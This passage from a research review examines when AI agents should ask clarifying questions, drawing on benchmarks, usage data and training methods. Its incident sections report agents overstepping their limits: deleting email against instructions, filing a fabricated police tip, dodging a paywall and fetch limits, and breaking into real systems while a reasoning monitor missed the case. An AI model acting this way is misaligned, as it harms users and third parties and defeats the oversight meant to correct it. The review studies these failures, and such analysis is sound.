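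| Software repair: goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Software repair: constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Software repair: input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Software repair: context | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

In some of the results for tool use and office work, answers that came after the midpoint of a task left agents worse off than no answer. In software repair, even an answer 90 per cent of the way through was better than none for every kind of information, so the abstract's warning about late answers doesn't hold for all tasks. This may be because an agent repairing software can rewrite its changes until it submits them. If so, the timing of an answer matters most when the work is hard to undo.

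The numbers are rough. In the last row, agents did worse with full instructions than with the information missing throughout, which can only be noise. The tool-using tasks took just 6 to 20 steps, so "10 per cent" means the first or second step, and the finding about goals amounts to advice to settle the goal before starting.

When an answer comes late, the agent wastes work even if it recovers. In the office tasks, as the answer came later, the share of the agent's earlier steps that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero to 21.7 per cent. Some of those steps were probably useful exploration, so that share is an upper limit on the waste.

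The researchers also let three models ask questions at any point, in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that the models ask too late, at least about goals. This is plausible, but the evidence for an early window comes from the tool-using tasks. In the office tasks, the timing of an answer about the goal made no clear difference.

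These rates vary with the task and with the software that connects a model to its tools. On office tasks from the same collection, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87 per cent of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in 32 per cent. Huang and colleagues ran every model with four different connecting programs. Agents asked in 26.6 per cent of incomplete tasks with one program and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three. A developer therefore can't expect a model's asking rate in a published test to hold in a different product.

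### How simulated users differ from real ones

The simulated users in most of these tests are always available, answer at once and know exactly what is missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be more cooperative than real people. The users in *PersonaCUABench* were less reliable. Seventy-eight per cent of their answers added details that were not in the task, and 9 per cent contradicted it. Agents that received a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. On the same tasks, four models did better in runs where they asked a question than in runs where they didn't, and five did worse. Tests with users who answer perfectly probably overstate the value of asking, as the rule for fallible answers would predict.

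The gaps in the test instructions are also artificial. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened reports with vague reports from real users, the real ones contained more code, error messages and links, along with half-finished sentences. Real reports would give an agent more to work with, but might also make it harder to notice that something was missing. Pu and colleagues deleted information in their main tests. In a smaller trial, they replaced it with vague phrases such as "the file" and noticed that agents often made confident mistakes as a result, whereas deleting the information completely could prompt agents to ask a question.

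Tests also contain far more incomplete instructions than an agent is likely to meet in daily work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 real instructions lack something important. With the error rates of Claude Sonnet 4 under the strongest encouragement, an agent would ask about 41 of the incomplete instructions and about 29 of the 950 complete ones, so roughly four in ten questions would be needless. With the rates of Claude Sonnet 3.5 under moderate encouragement, it would ask about 46 of the incomplete instructions and 228 of the complete ones. Most users would turn off that agent's questions, even though Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose correctly 84 per cent of the time in a test where half the reports were incomplete.

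Few of the tests penalize an agent for taking up the user's time. Pu and colleagues came closest, by varying how they described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the 100 tool-using tasks. One prompt described a supervisor who was waiting to answer questions, and another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With the supervisor, the agent asked 266 questions and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. With the executive, it asked 124 and the score rose by 16.7 points. The agent also asked most often about critical gaps and least often about harmless ones.

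The 124 questions the agent asked the executive added about 0.13 points each, while the 142 extra questions it asked the supervisor added about 0.06 each. The agent could tell to some extent which questions were more valuable, and it left out less valuable ones when told that the executive was very busy. But the experiment didn't quantify the harm of an interruption, so it can't show whether either agent asked the right number of questions.

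## What do deployed agents do, and what has gone wrong?

Outside such tests, an agent can't assume the user is ready to answer, and it has to judge whether a question is welcome. It starts from whatever general guidance its developer gave the model.

### What developers tell their models

Askell and Carlsmith advise Claude to ask about genuine ambiguity, but not to ask more than necessary on simple tasks. They attach no probability or list of actions to this advice because they generally prefer cultivating judgement to writing rules. Rules fail to anticipate every situation, and Askell and Carlsmith would rather trust Claude as people trust an experienced senior professional. They accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to check. They think firm rules make more sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would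 invite manipulation.

They also worry that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behavior broadly. A model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. By the same reasoning, a model trained to confirm every step might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping the user.

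In the 27 October 2025 version of its published guidance, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to identify actions that are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In an essay about the document, OpenAI adds that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

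OpenAI's test is closer to the value of information because it concerns the action, whereas Anthropic's concerns the instruction, and a doubt that wouldn't change the action gives no reason to ask. Both tests would support asking before emailing a confidential contract to one of two Jordans. For the revocable link, OpenAI's guidance leans towards picking a Jordan and keeping the effects small, while Anthropic's leaves the agent to decide whether sharing a link counts as a simple task.

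The two companies also limit what an agent may do on its own judgement. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to undermine an authorised person who tells it to stop, even if Claude is confident in its reasoning. OpenAI settles conflicts between instructions with a "chain of command", and it treats following malicious instructions hidden in a website as an error. But phrases such as "as appropriate" leave the model to judge when to ask for clarification, so the only way to find out when it asks is to observe it.

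### How often agents stop and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real use of AI agents from late 2025 to early 2026, much of it in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the sessions instead of reading them themselves.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than the interruptions did. An agent following the ask threshold would behave this way, because on harder tasks there are more ways to misread the user and a misreading wastes more work. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly. Some of the stops may also come from Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan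 before changing anything.

These were the common reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 turns. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The last column applies the earlier distinction between wishes, facts and permission.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | What the doubt was mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Wishes |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts |
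| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Wishes |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Permission |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

Nearly half of Claude's stops concerned what the user wanted, but vague requests accounted for only 13 per cent. More often, Claude had found several ways to reach the goal and asked the user to choose. Tests that delete part of an instruction don't cover this kind of question well.

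Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of interruptions. An earlier question might have prevented some of these, but it could not have prevented the 5 per cent of interruptions in which users changed their requirements partway through.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to newcomers checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach is close to report and proceed, with the user watching the reports.

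Other explanations could account for part of the change. Claude Code requires approval by default, so some people may have switched that setting off because they found it tedious. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Programming suits this kind of supervision unusually well because people can run the code and undo most changes.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement was apparent in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, and Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A threshold for asking that is tuned to the average action could be badly wrong for these.

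### Exceeding the user's authority

Usage data can show that an agent asked for clarification, but not whether it stayed within its instructions when it didn't ask. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives several threads and deletes a few promotions itself. The user loses nothing important, but the researchers count this as a failure because the user had authorised only suggestions.

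One study collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task specified the instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions the user had not authorised. It also included a source of pressure, such as a vague scope, a tempting shortcut or a colleague without authority who urged an extra step. In 118 tasks the pressure was malicious, such as a forged approval. The agent could always finish the task properly, but nothing prevented it from taking the unauthorised actions.

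Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs, which tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and with three different connecting programs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for one of GLM 5.3. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 per cent) as at high (19.1 per cent).

Zhang and colleagues built every task in their experiment around a situation likely to tempt an agent to overstep. The results therefore don't support, for ordinary work, their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. They are better evidence about which situations lead agents to overstep. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6 per cent under malicious ones, so protecting an agent from attackers would leave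 much of the problem in place.

Agents were also little more cautious when the stakes were higher. They overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs when the unauthorised action would do direct harm and in 20.8 per cent when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that weighed potential losses, as decision theory recommends, would have been much more careful in the harmful cases.

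Agents that overstepped on a task tended to do so again on the same task. The researchers ran 30 tasks three times with each of the 24 configurations. If each run had an independent 19 per cent chance of overstepping, about 47 per cent of these sets of three would contain at least one violation, but only 24.3 per cent did. This consistency should help developers find the problem situations by testing.

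Agents that asked something before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. The simulated user replied whenever an agent made contact and refused any unauthorised action it proposed, but never volunteered what was off limits. The difference doesn't prove that asking helped, because a cautious agent may both ask more and overstep less.

Many of the questions also came too late to help. In 313 runs the agent both asked and overstepped, and in 214 of those it asked only after its first unauthorised action. The published counts imply that agents asked before overstepping in 2,034 runs and went on to overstep in 99 of them, or 4.9 per cent. That figure overstates how much early questions help, because an agent that oversteps at its second step has little chance to ask first.

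The limits of an agent's authority can be ambiguous. In one task, a user told an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer thought this exceeded the instruction, while the AI judge considered the extra details harmless context. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs they both assessed, so such disagreements have little effect on the total, but a real user could agree with either.

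### An inbox and a lost instruction

A real case from 23 February 2026 closely resembles the researchers' email example. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox, but this time the agent began deleting emails. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer hosting it.

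Yue's instruction to wait was clear. The most likely cause is that the agent's software dropped the instruction when condensing a long record to fit the model's working memory. When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". That reply is poor evidence that the model had the instruction in memory and ignored it while deleting, because her question had just reminded it.

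A better threshold for asking could have helped only as a backup, because Yue had already told the agent to ask before every action. An agent that had forgotten her rule might still have asked if it treated deleting someone's mail as a serious step. Since she wanted only suggestions, permission to read mail but not delete it would have been more reliable. Once the deletions had begun, she needed a way to stop the agent that didn't depend on it obeying a message.

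SmarterArticles describes another example where asking would have helped more directly, from research by Yubin Qu and colleagues on coding agents that do too much. Claude Code receives a cleanup job and removes every file it finds, including the only copy of a production system's credentials. "Clean up" has several plausible meanings, and acting on one of them causes a permanent loss. The user could have clarified which one they meant in one reply.

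### Forms on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, discloses several cases in which Claude models did things on real websites that they should not have done, including one that involved an unsolved murder.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. In July it reached a page about a homicide that had a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the site contained no description of the killer.

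The Philadelphia police system flagged the AI model's fake murder tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

This happened because a prohibition was missing and the agent misjudged why the others existed. Those prohibitions are evidently meant to keep a test from affecting real people, and a false tip to the police defeats that purpose. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments, where agents rarely asked about constraints that nobody had mentioned.

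A better threshold would have helped by making the model skip the page rather than ask about it. There may have been nobody to ask in an automated test, and skipping would have lost almost nothing because another random webpage would have served as well. If a false police tip does even 50 times as much harm as one more example task does good, the model should have submitted the tip only if it was more than 98 per cent sure that Anthropic would approve.

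The other disclosures have different causes. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that a Claude agent submitted a federal government form after being explicitly told not to. If the instruction was that clear, the agent ignored it, and no threshold for asking would have helped because there was nothing to clarify.

Another agent exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. The fee was a clear sign that the agent lacked permission. Asking "This data costs money. Should I pay or do without it?" would have left the decision to someone with the authority to make it. Anthropic also describes models that used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetched webpages for them. An agent that treats such barriers as technical problems will never compare its confidence with a threshold, because it doesn't recognize that it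 needs permission.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Bot Mutiny reports that the company still turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

### Evidence explained away

Anthropic considers an earlier group of incidents much more serious. Its September 2026 assessment covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In July, Anthropic said the incidents looked closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. After further tests, it concluded that the models had also weighed the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly to finish their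 tasks.

The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the task history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When the researchers edited the record to make the signs of a real system clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

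The main cause was therefore that the model held on to a false belief despite the evidence and was willing to risk harm even when it had doubts. A stricter threshold for asking would have done little, because the model's tendency to push towards finishing the task appears to have inflated its estimate of the chance that it was right. The model would have needed a better estimate, or someone else to check it.

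Checks by someone else can also fail. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have caught the other incidents but missed this one, because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A manager who relies on an agent's summary to answer its question could make the same mistake.

A question would have been more useful in the case of Claude Opus 4.7. The model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Asking "Is this company part of the exercise?" would have exposed its mistake of treating access as permission.

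In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent can halt only if the software provides a way to do so.

In a simulated replication of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world because the models said, this time correctly, that they were in a simulation.

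### More permission than the task needs

OpenClaw could delete emails when it only needed to read them, and the models in the cybersecurity tests could access the whole internet when they were supposed to have no access. These permissions allowed the agents' misjudgements of their instructions to do damage, though they didn't cause the misjudgements.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) explains why agents in companies so often have more access than they need. Companies grant permissions by role and change them slowly, but they assign work by task, and the tasks may change every hour. An agent assigned to fix one automated build of a program may therefore have an account that can cancel every build in the project. Its assignment exists only in the text of its instructions, which the software can't enforce.

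Narrower permissions can't fully replace judgement, because some tasks require the same permissions that make a mistake possible. An agent that sends contracts needs permission to send email, which also lets it send a contract to the wrong Jordan.

### Why incidents cannot give a rate

A failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of the occasions on which they could have happened. Incident reports supply neither.

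Even a company that searches its own records can miss failures. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which agents also had internet access, where a fourth incident was found in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a meaninglessly low rate, because only 9.2 million of those transcripts contained enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. A rate based on the cybersecurity tests alone would be a poor guide to ordinary use, because ordinary users don't normally instruct an agent to break into a computer.

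Like the military cases, the public ones are a selected sample. Zhang and colleagues took their 44 cases from English-language sources, and they warn that these may reflect which failures people document and share. An agent that misfiles an accountant's invoices is less newsworthy than one that deletes the email of an AI safety specialist at Meta, and its mistake may never be noticed.

Surveys don't show how often agents overstep. Cross cites one by the company Salt Security in which 49.8 per cent of security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. A firm whose agents overstepped about ten times in a million actions in a year would give the same answer as a firm whose agents overstepped every hour. Many respondents could not have counted unauthorised actions anyway, since only 12.5 per cent of organisations could consistently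 trace an agent's activity from the first instruction to the final result.

Incident reports also record only the cases where an agent acted when it should have asked. A user whose agent asks 30 needless questions in a day may switch it off, but nobody investigates. A developer who adjusted an agent only in response to incidents would therefore keep making it ask more, even if it already asked too much.

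## Which methods help agents ask at the right time?

Developers can prompt an agent to ask more questions, but in tests of different prompts this often added needless questions along with useful ones. In 2026, researchers tried three other approaches: having the agent calculate the value of each question, training a model to ask better questions, and using a second agent to notice missing information.

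### Calculating what a question is worth

In January 2026 Dong and colleagues implemented their rule that an agent should ask the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and act when no question is worth asking. A language model provides most of the numbers the rule needs. It estimates the probability of each thing the user might mean and of each answer to a question. For each possible answer, it then re-estimates the probabilities of what the user means as if the user had given that answer.

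This method needs no training or confidence threshold, but someone still has to specify how valuable success is and how much each question burdens the user.

The researchers tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The agents guessed which of 100 animals a user had in mind, diagnosed one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, predicted which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopped from instructions with details removed. A correct animal guess earned 1 point, and a correct diagnosis earned 10. The procedure matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and penalty for asking.

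These were the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and disease tasks together:

| Cost of each question | Best alternative | Its score | Value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
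| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The best alternative changes from row to row, which makes it hard to choose one threshold in advance. The researchers found the best one for each row by trying nine settings. A developer facing a new task usually can't do that, so even matching the best alternative is a good result.

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings", but the 1.36-point gain came at the middle cost, and the procedure lost at the two highest. In the last row, the agent could have scored 0 by asking nothing, so it must have overestimated what its questions were worth. This may be because it picks the question with the highest estimated value, and when estimates are rough, the highest is often too high. Looking only one question ahead can't explain the overestimate, since that shortcut tends to make an agent ask too little.

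The procedure responded to the stakes. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 in both tasks, yet the procedure kept asking about a patient for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped. However, the researchers supplied the possible actions and questions in advance, so the experiments tested how well the agent chose among questions, not whether it could think of them.

### Simulating what the user might say

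Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published a method in September 2026 that writes its own questions. They call it REVOIR, for "Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning". With the two Jordans, it would work roughly like this:

1. A language model reads the conversation and proposes possible intents in plain words, such as "send the contract to Jordan at the client firm for signature" and "send it to Jordan in finance to check the payment terms".
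2. The model scores how well each intent fits the conversation, and the program uses the scores as weights.
3. The model drafts an action and scores it against each intent. The weighted average is the immediate value of acting.
4. The model drafts several questions. For each one, the program supposes that one of the intents is true, simulates the user's answer, revises the weights and values the best action that would follow.
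5. If the user can correct the agent afterwards, the program also simulates the correction and values the agent's second attempt.
6. The program subtracts the burden on the user. The agent asks if asking still comes out ahead of acting, and otherwise acts.

One test penalized long messages. The penalty was zero up to a set number of words, then rose steadily to 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice that number. A long question therefore had to be more useful than a short one to be worth asking.

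That test used 2,000 ambiguous questions, with a second language model playing the user. When the agent's first answer was final, REVOIR gave better answers than ordinary prompting. Two variants came close to REVOIR's accuracy, one that chose questions by information gain and one that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

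The second test was a simulated kitchen with over 230 objects. The agent had to prepare meals for users with preferences they hadn't mentioned, such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". All the methods in this table ran on the same model, Llama 3.1 70B:

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| REVOIR, given examples of users, tested on those users | 58.8% |
| REVOIR, given the same examples, tested on new users | 56.0% |
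| REVOIR without examples, on the same two groups | 51.5% and 49.5% |
| A policy fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions | 44% |

The fine-tuned policy also asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. The 56.0 per cent figure is the better guide to how REVOIR would do with a stranger. REVOIR beat an agent that always asked by about six points, so the choice of questions evidently mattered more than their number. It did so even though it had to ask everything before it started cooking, while the others could ask as they went. But it left more than 40 per cent of preferences unsatisfied.

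The kitchen test provides little evidence of how REVOIR handles a busy user, because the researchers set the penalty for asking a question at only 0.0005, to match methods that had no such penalty. At that setting, a question was worth asking if it raised the expected share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points.

### Why it asks less when users can correct it

Suppose someone asks when London hosted the Olympics, which it did in 1908, 1948 and 2012. The agent estimates a 70 per cent chance that they mean 2012. If it asks 100 such users which Games they mean, all 100 have to reply. If it answers "2012" instead, only the 30 or so who meant an earlier Games have to reply, and everyone still gets the right date.

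REVOIR can derive this because it includes the value of the second attempt in the value of acting. A question is then worth asking only if it achieves more than a correction would. For example, "No, not that one" would still leave two possible Games, whereas an answer to "Which Games?" would identify the right one.

In tests with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers compared users who could correct an answer with users who couldn't. REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could make corrections, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. Every other method asked more questions and needed more messages in total.

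The framework also allows for the harm a wrong action does to the user, so REVOIR could in principle distinguish the confidential email from the revocable link, but someone would have to specify how large that harm is.

### Rewarding questions for what they reveal

Simulating conversations before each decision takes many calls to a language model. Training takes a lot of computation once, but the model can then decide quickly.

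*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, from June 2026, trains a small model to sit beside a customer-service agent. After each of the agent's tool calls, the small model reads the result and either puts a question to the user or stays silent. During training, the program knows the user's true goal and rewards a question according to how much the exchange helped the small model to predict it:

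**Reward = [log P(goal, given the conversation, question and answer) − log P(goal, given the conversation)] / L**

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the text of the goal, and L is the length of that text in tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. Suppose the goal is one token, "client", and the model gives it a probability of 50 per cent. "Which Jordan?" raises this to 98 per cent and earns log(0.98/0.5), or about 0.67. "Is the contract ready to send?" leaves it at 50 per cent and earns nothing. A question that lowers it to 45 per cent loses about 0.11. Silence always earns zero, so the model learns to stay quiet when the expected reward for asking is negative.

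The researchers told the simulated user to release information only when a question was specific and relevant. If it had revealed its goal in response to any question, the model would have earned high rewards for vague ones.

The researchers trained the model on 500 retail conversations, then tested it with five agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with 1.2 questions per task. With a larger model that hadn't had this training, the average was 2.6 questions per task and success fell slightly, to 23.0 per cent. In a separate comparison, the researchers rewarded questions that a language model judged to be good. The agent then succeeded less often than it did with no questions (13.2 against 15.4 per cent), so questions that seem sensible can still reduce success.

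These are small improvements on small sets of tasks. The average gain of 5.4 points on airline tasks amounts to fewer than three more successes per agent. One reason the gains were small is that the agents were weak. The agent in the separate comparison succeeded on only 18 per cent of tasks even when it had the user's full intent from the start. The trained model's questions brought it to 17.8 per cent, so better information could have added almost nothing more.

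Like any measure of information gained, the reward also ignores the stakes.

### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe a training method called CIGAsk that rewards two skills separately. For how to ask, the program compares how likely the correct answer looks with and without the user's reply. A frozen copy of the original model makes this comparison, so the standard stays fixed while the model in training changes. For when to ask, the program uses labels that mark each query as ambiguous or clear:

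| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

The main test used questions about financial tables. In one example, the user asked, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without the training asked for "more context", got no new information and answered incorrectly. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

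The trained model, which has seven billion parameters, asked for clarification on 87 per cent of the ambiguous queries and 26 per cent of the clear ones. Before this stage of training, it never asked. When the same base model was given a prompt that only allowed questions, it asked more often on clear queries (41 per cent) than on ambiguous ones (33 per cent).

When trained without the reward for when to ask, the model asked about only 17 per cent of the ambiguous queries. When trained without the reward for how to ask, it asked about 76 per cent, but its answers after asking were less accurate. The share of ambiguous queries it asked about fell to 23 per cent when the model in training, rather than the frozen copy, scored its questions.

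Asking about 26 per cent of clear queries produces many needless questions, because only 16 per cent of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. If the same share holds for the 1,952 test queries, the model asked about roughly 273 ambiguous queries and 426 clear ones, so six in ten of its questions were needless.

The rewards partly explain this. Let a be the model's estimate of the chance that a query is ambiguous. Asking earns 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) on average and not asking earns −0.3a, so asking is better when a is above one third. Li and colleagues advise developers to adjust the size of the bonus for their own users, but multiplying the bonus and both penalties by the same factor leaves this threshold unchanged. To move it, a developer has to change the penalty for a needless question relative to the other two values. This training therefore sets a threshold for asking, even if no one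 chose it, and the model applies it to trivial and serious matters alike.

### Training on gaps that appear during the work

Trinh and colleagues trained the model Qwen3 32B on tasks from HiL-Bench, where agents discover most gaps as they work. The model's reward rose by 0.3 for each question about a real gap and fell by 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about, up to 1.

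These numbers also imply that a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15 per cent chance of revealing a new gap. An average task has about 3.8 gaps, so finding one more adds about 0.26 to the final reward, on top of the 0.3. This low threshold suits models that ask too little.

Elfeki and colleagues report that training raised a model's Ask-F1 score by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Ask-F1 combines the relevance of an agent's questions with the share of gaps they resolve. The model also completed more tasks. Training on database tasks alone improved its questions on software tasks it had never seen, and Trinh and colleagues found smaller gains on database tasks after training on software tasks. They conclude that the model learned to recognise doubts it couldn't resolve alone, rather than a list of things to ask about databases.

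The transfer supports that conclusion, but another explanation fits too. Every task in HiL-Bench has at least three gaps, so a model could do better on both kinds of task partly by learning that something is always missing. Precision improved along with recall, which means the model wasn't just asking more. But the experiment doesn't show whether it would avoid asking questions when the instructions were complete, as they usually are in ordinary work. Each test also used only 30 held-out tasks.

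### Giving the job to a second agent

An agent repairing software has a lot to keep track of besides what the user left out, so *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) divides the work between two agents. One edits the code, while the other monitors the record of its actions and looks for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the pair resolved 69.4 per cent of software issues whose descriptions lacked details, compared with 61.2 per cent for a single agent that could also ask questions.

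*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for developers, gives more of the results. With no questions, the agent resolved 54.8 per cent, and with full descriptions 70.4 per cent, so the pair of agents recovered nearly all of the loss. The percentages in the article imply these numbers of issues:

| | Issues | Resolved without questions | Resolved by the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
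| The two agents asked something | 344 | 153 | 227 |
| The two agents asked nothing | 156 | 121 | 120 |
| Total | 500 | 274 | 347 |

The second row is the best evidence that the detector chose well, because not asking about those issues lost almost nothing. The first row is more mixed because some of the questions were probably unnecessary. An agent that couldn't ask still resolved 153 of those 344 issues.

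The pair also asked earlier. The single agent asked 44 per cent of its questions late in the task, whereas the pair asked 85 per cent of theirs in the early and middle stages. Asking more questions didn't bring more success. With Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, the pair asked on 87 per cent of issues and asked nearly nine questions each time, compared with three for Claude, but resolved the same share of issues, 69.4 per cent.

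*CONTRA* (October 2026) argues that methods which leave the decision to the model's judgement, including the one in *Ask or Assume?*, often miss necessary questions. Its own method gathers many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. This second step resembles a value-of-information test without the probabilities. With a limit of five questions, CONTRA scored higher than *Ask or Assume?* with all four models tested, on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary questions. The two papers used different tasks, so the detector in *Ask or Assume?* may work well for incomplete bug reports and less well elsewhere.

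### Does the agent know how unsure it is?

All these methods can fail when the model misses an ambiguity. If the model doesn't account for the possibility of a second Jordan, it won't simulate a user who means that Jordan, so asking "Which Jordan?" will appear to have no value. A detector built on the same model may miss the ambiguity too.

A less extreme problem is a model that considers both Jordans but is too sure of one. Dong and colleagues checked for this by comparing the probability their models gave the likeliest possibility with how often it was right. The models were reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals and less so when diagnosing diseases. The reverse would be safer, since a wrong diagnosis counted ten times as much in their scoring. The procedure still did well overall, so an agent's probabilities can be somewhat wrong and still be useful. Both models date from 2025,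 and newer ones may be better or worse calibrated.

An agent can ask more on harder tasks without being well calibrated. *Ask or Assume?* showed that its pair of agents asked where questions helped, but not that their stated probabilities were accurate. A value-of-information calculation needs accurate probabilities. The March abstract described the agents as having "well-calibrated uncertainty", but a revised abstract uses the phrase "well-calibrated information-seeking behavior", which describes the evidence better.

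At every step, Matsnev has the agent report its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request separately, instead of giving a single confidence score. The uncertainty score runs from 0, when the request specifies everything, to 1, when critical details are missing. A score of 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference. Matsnev prompts the agent to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option. If the uncertainty score reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask. Matsnev reports better results than existing approaches on several benchmarks, but the fixed threshold still doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be.

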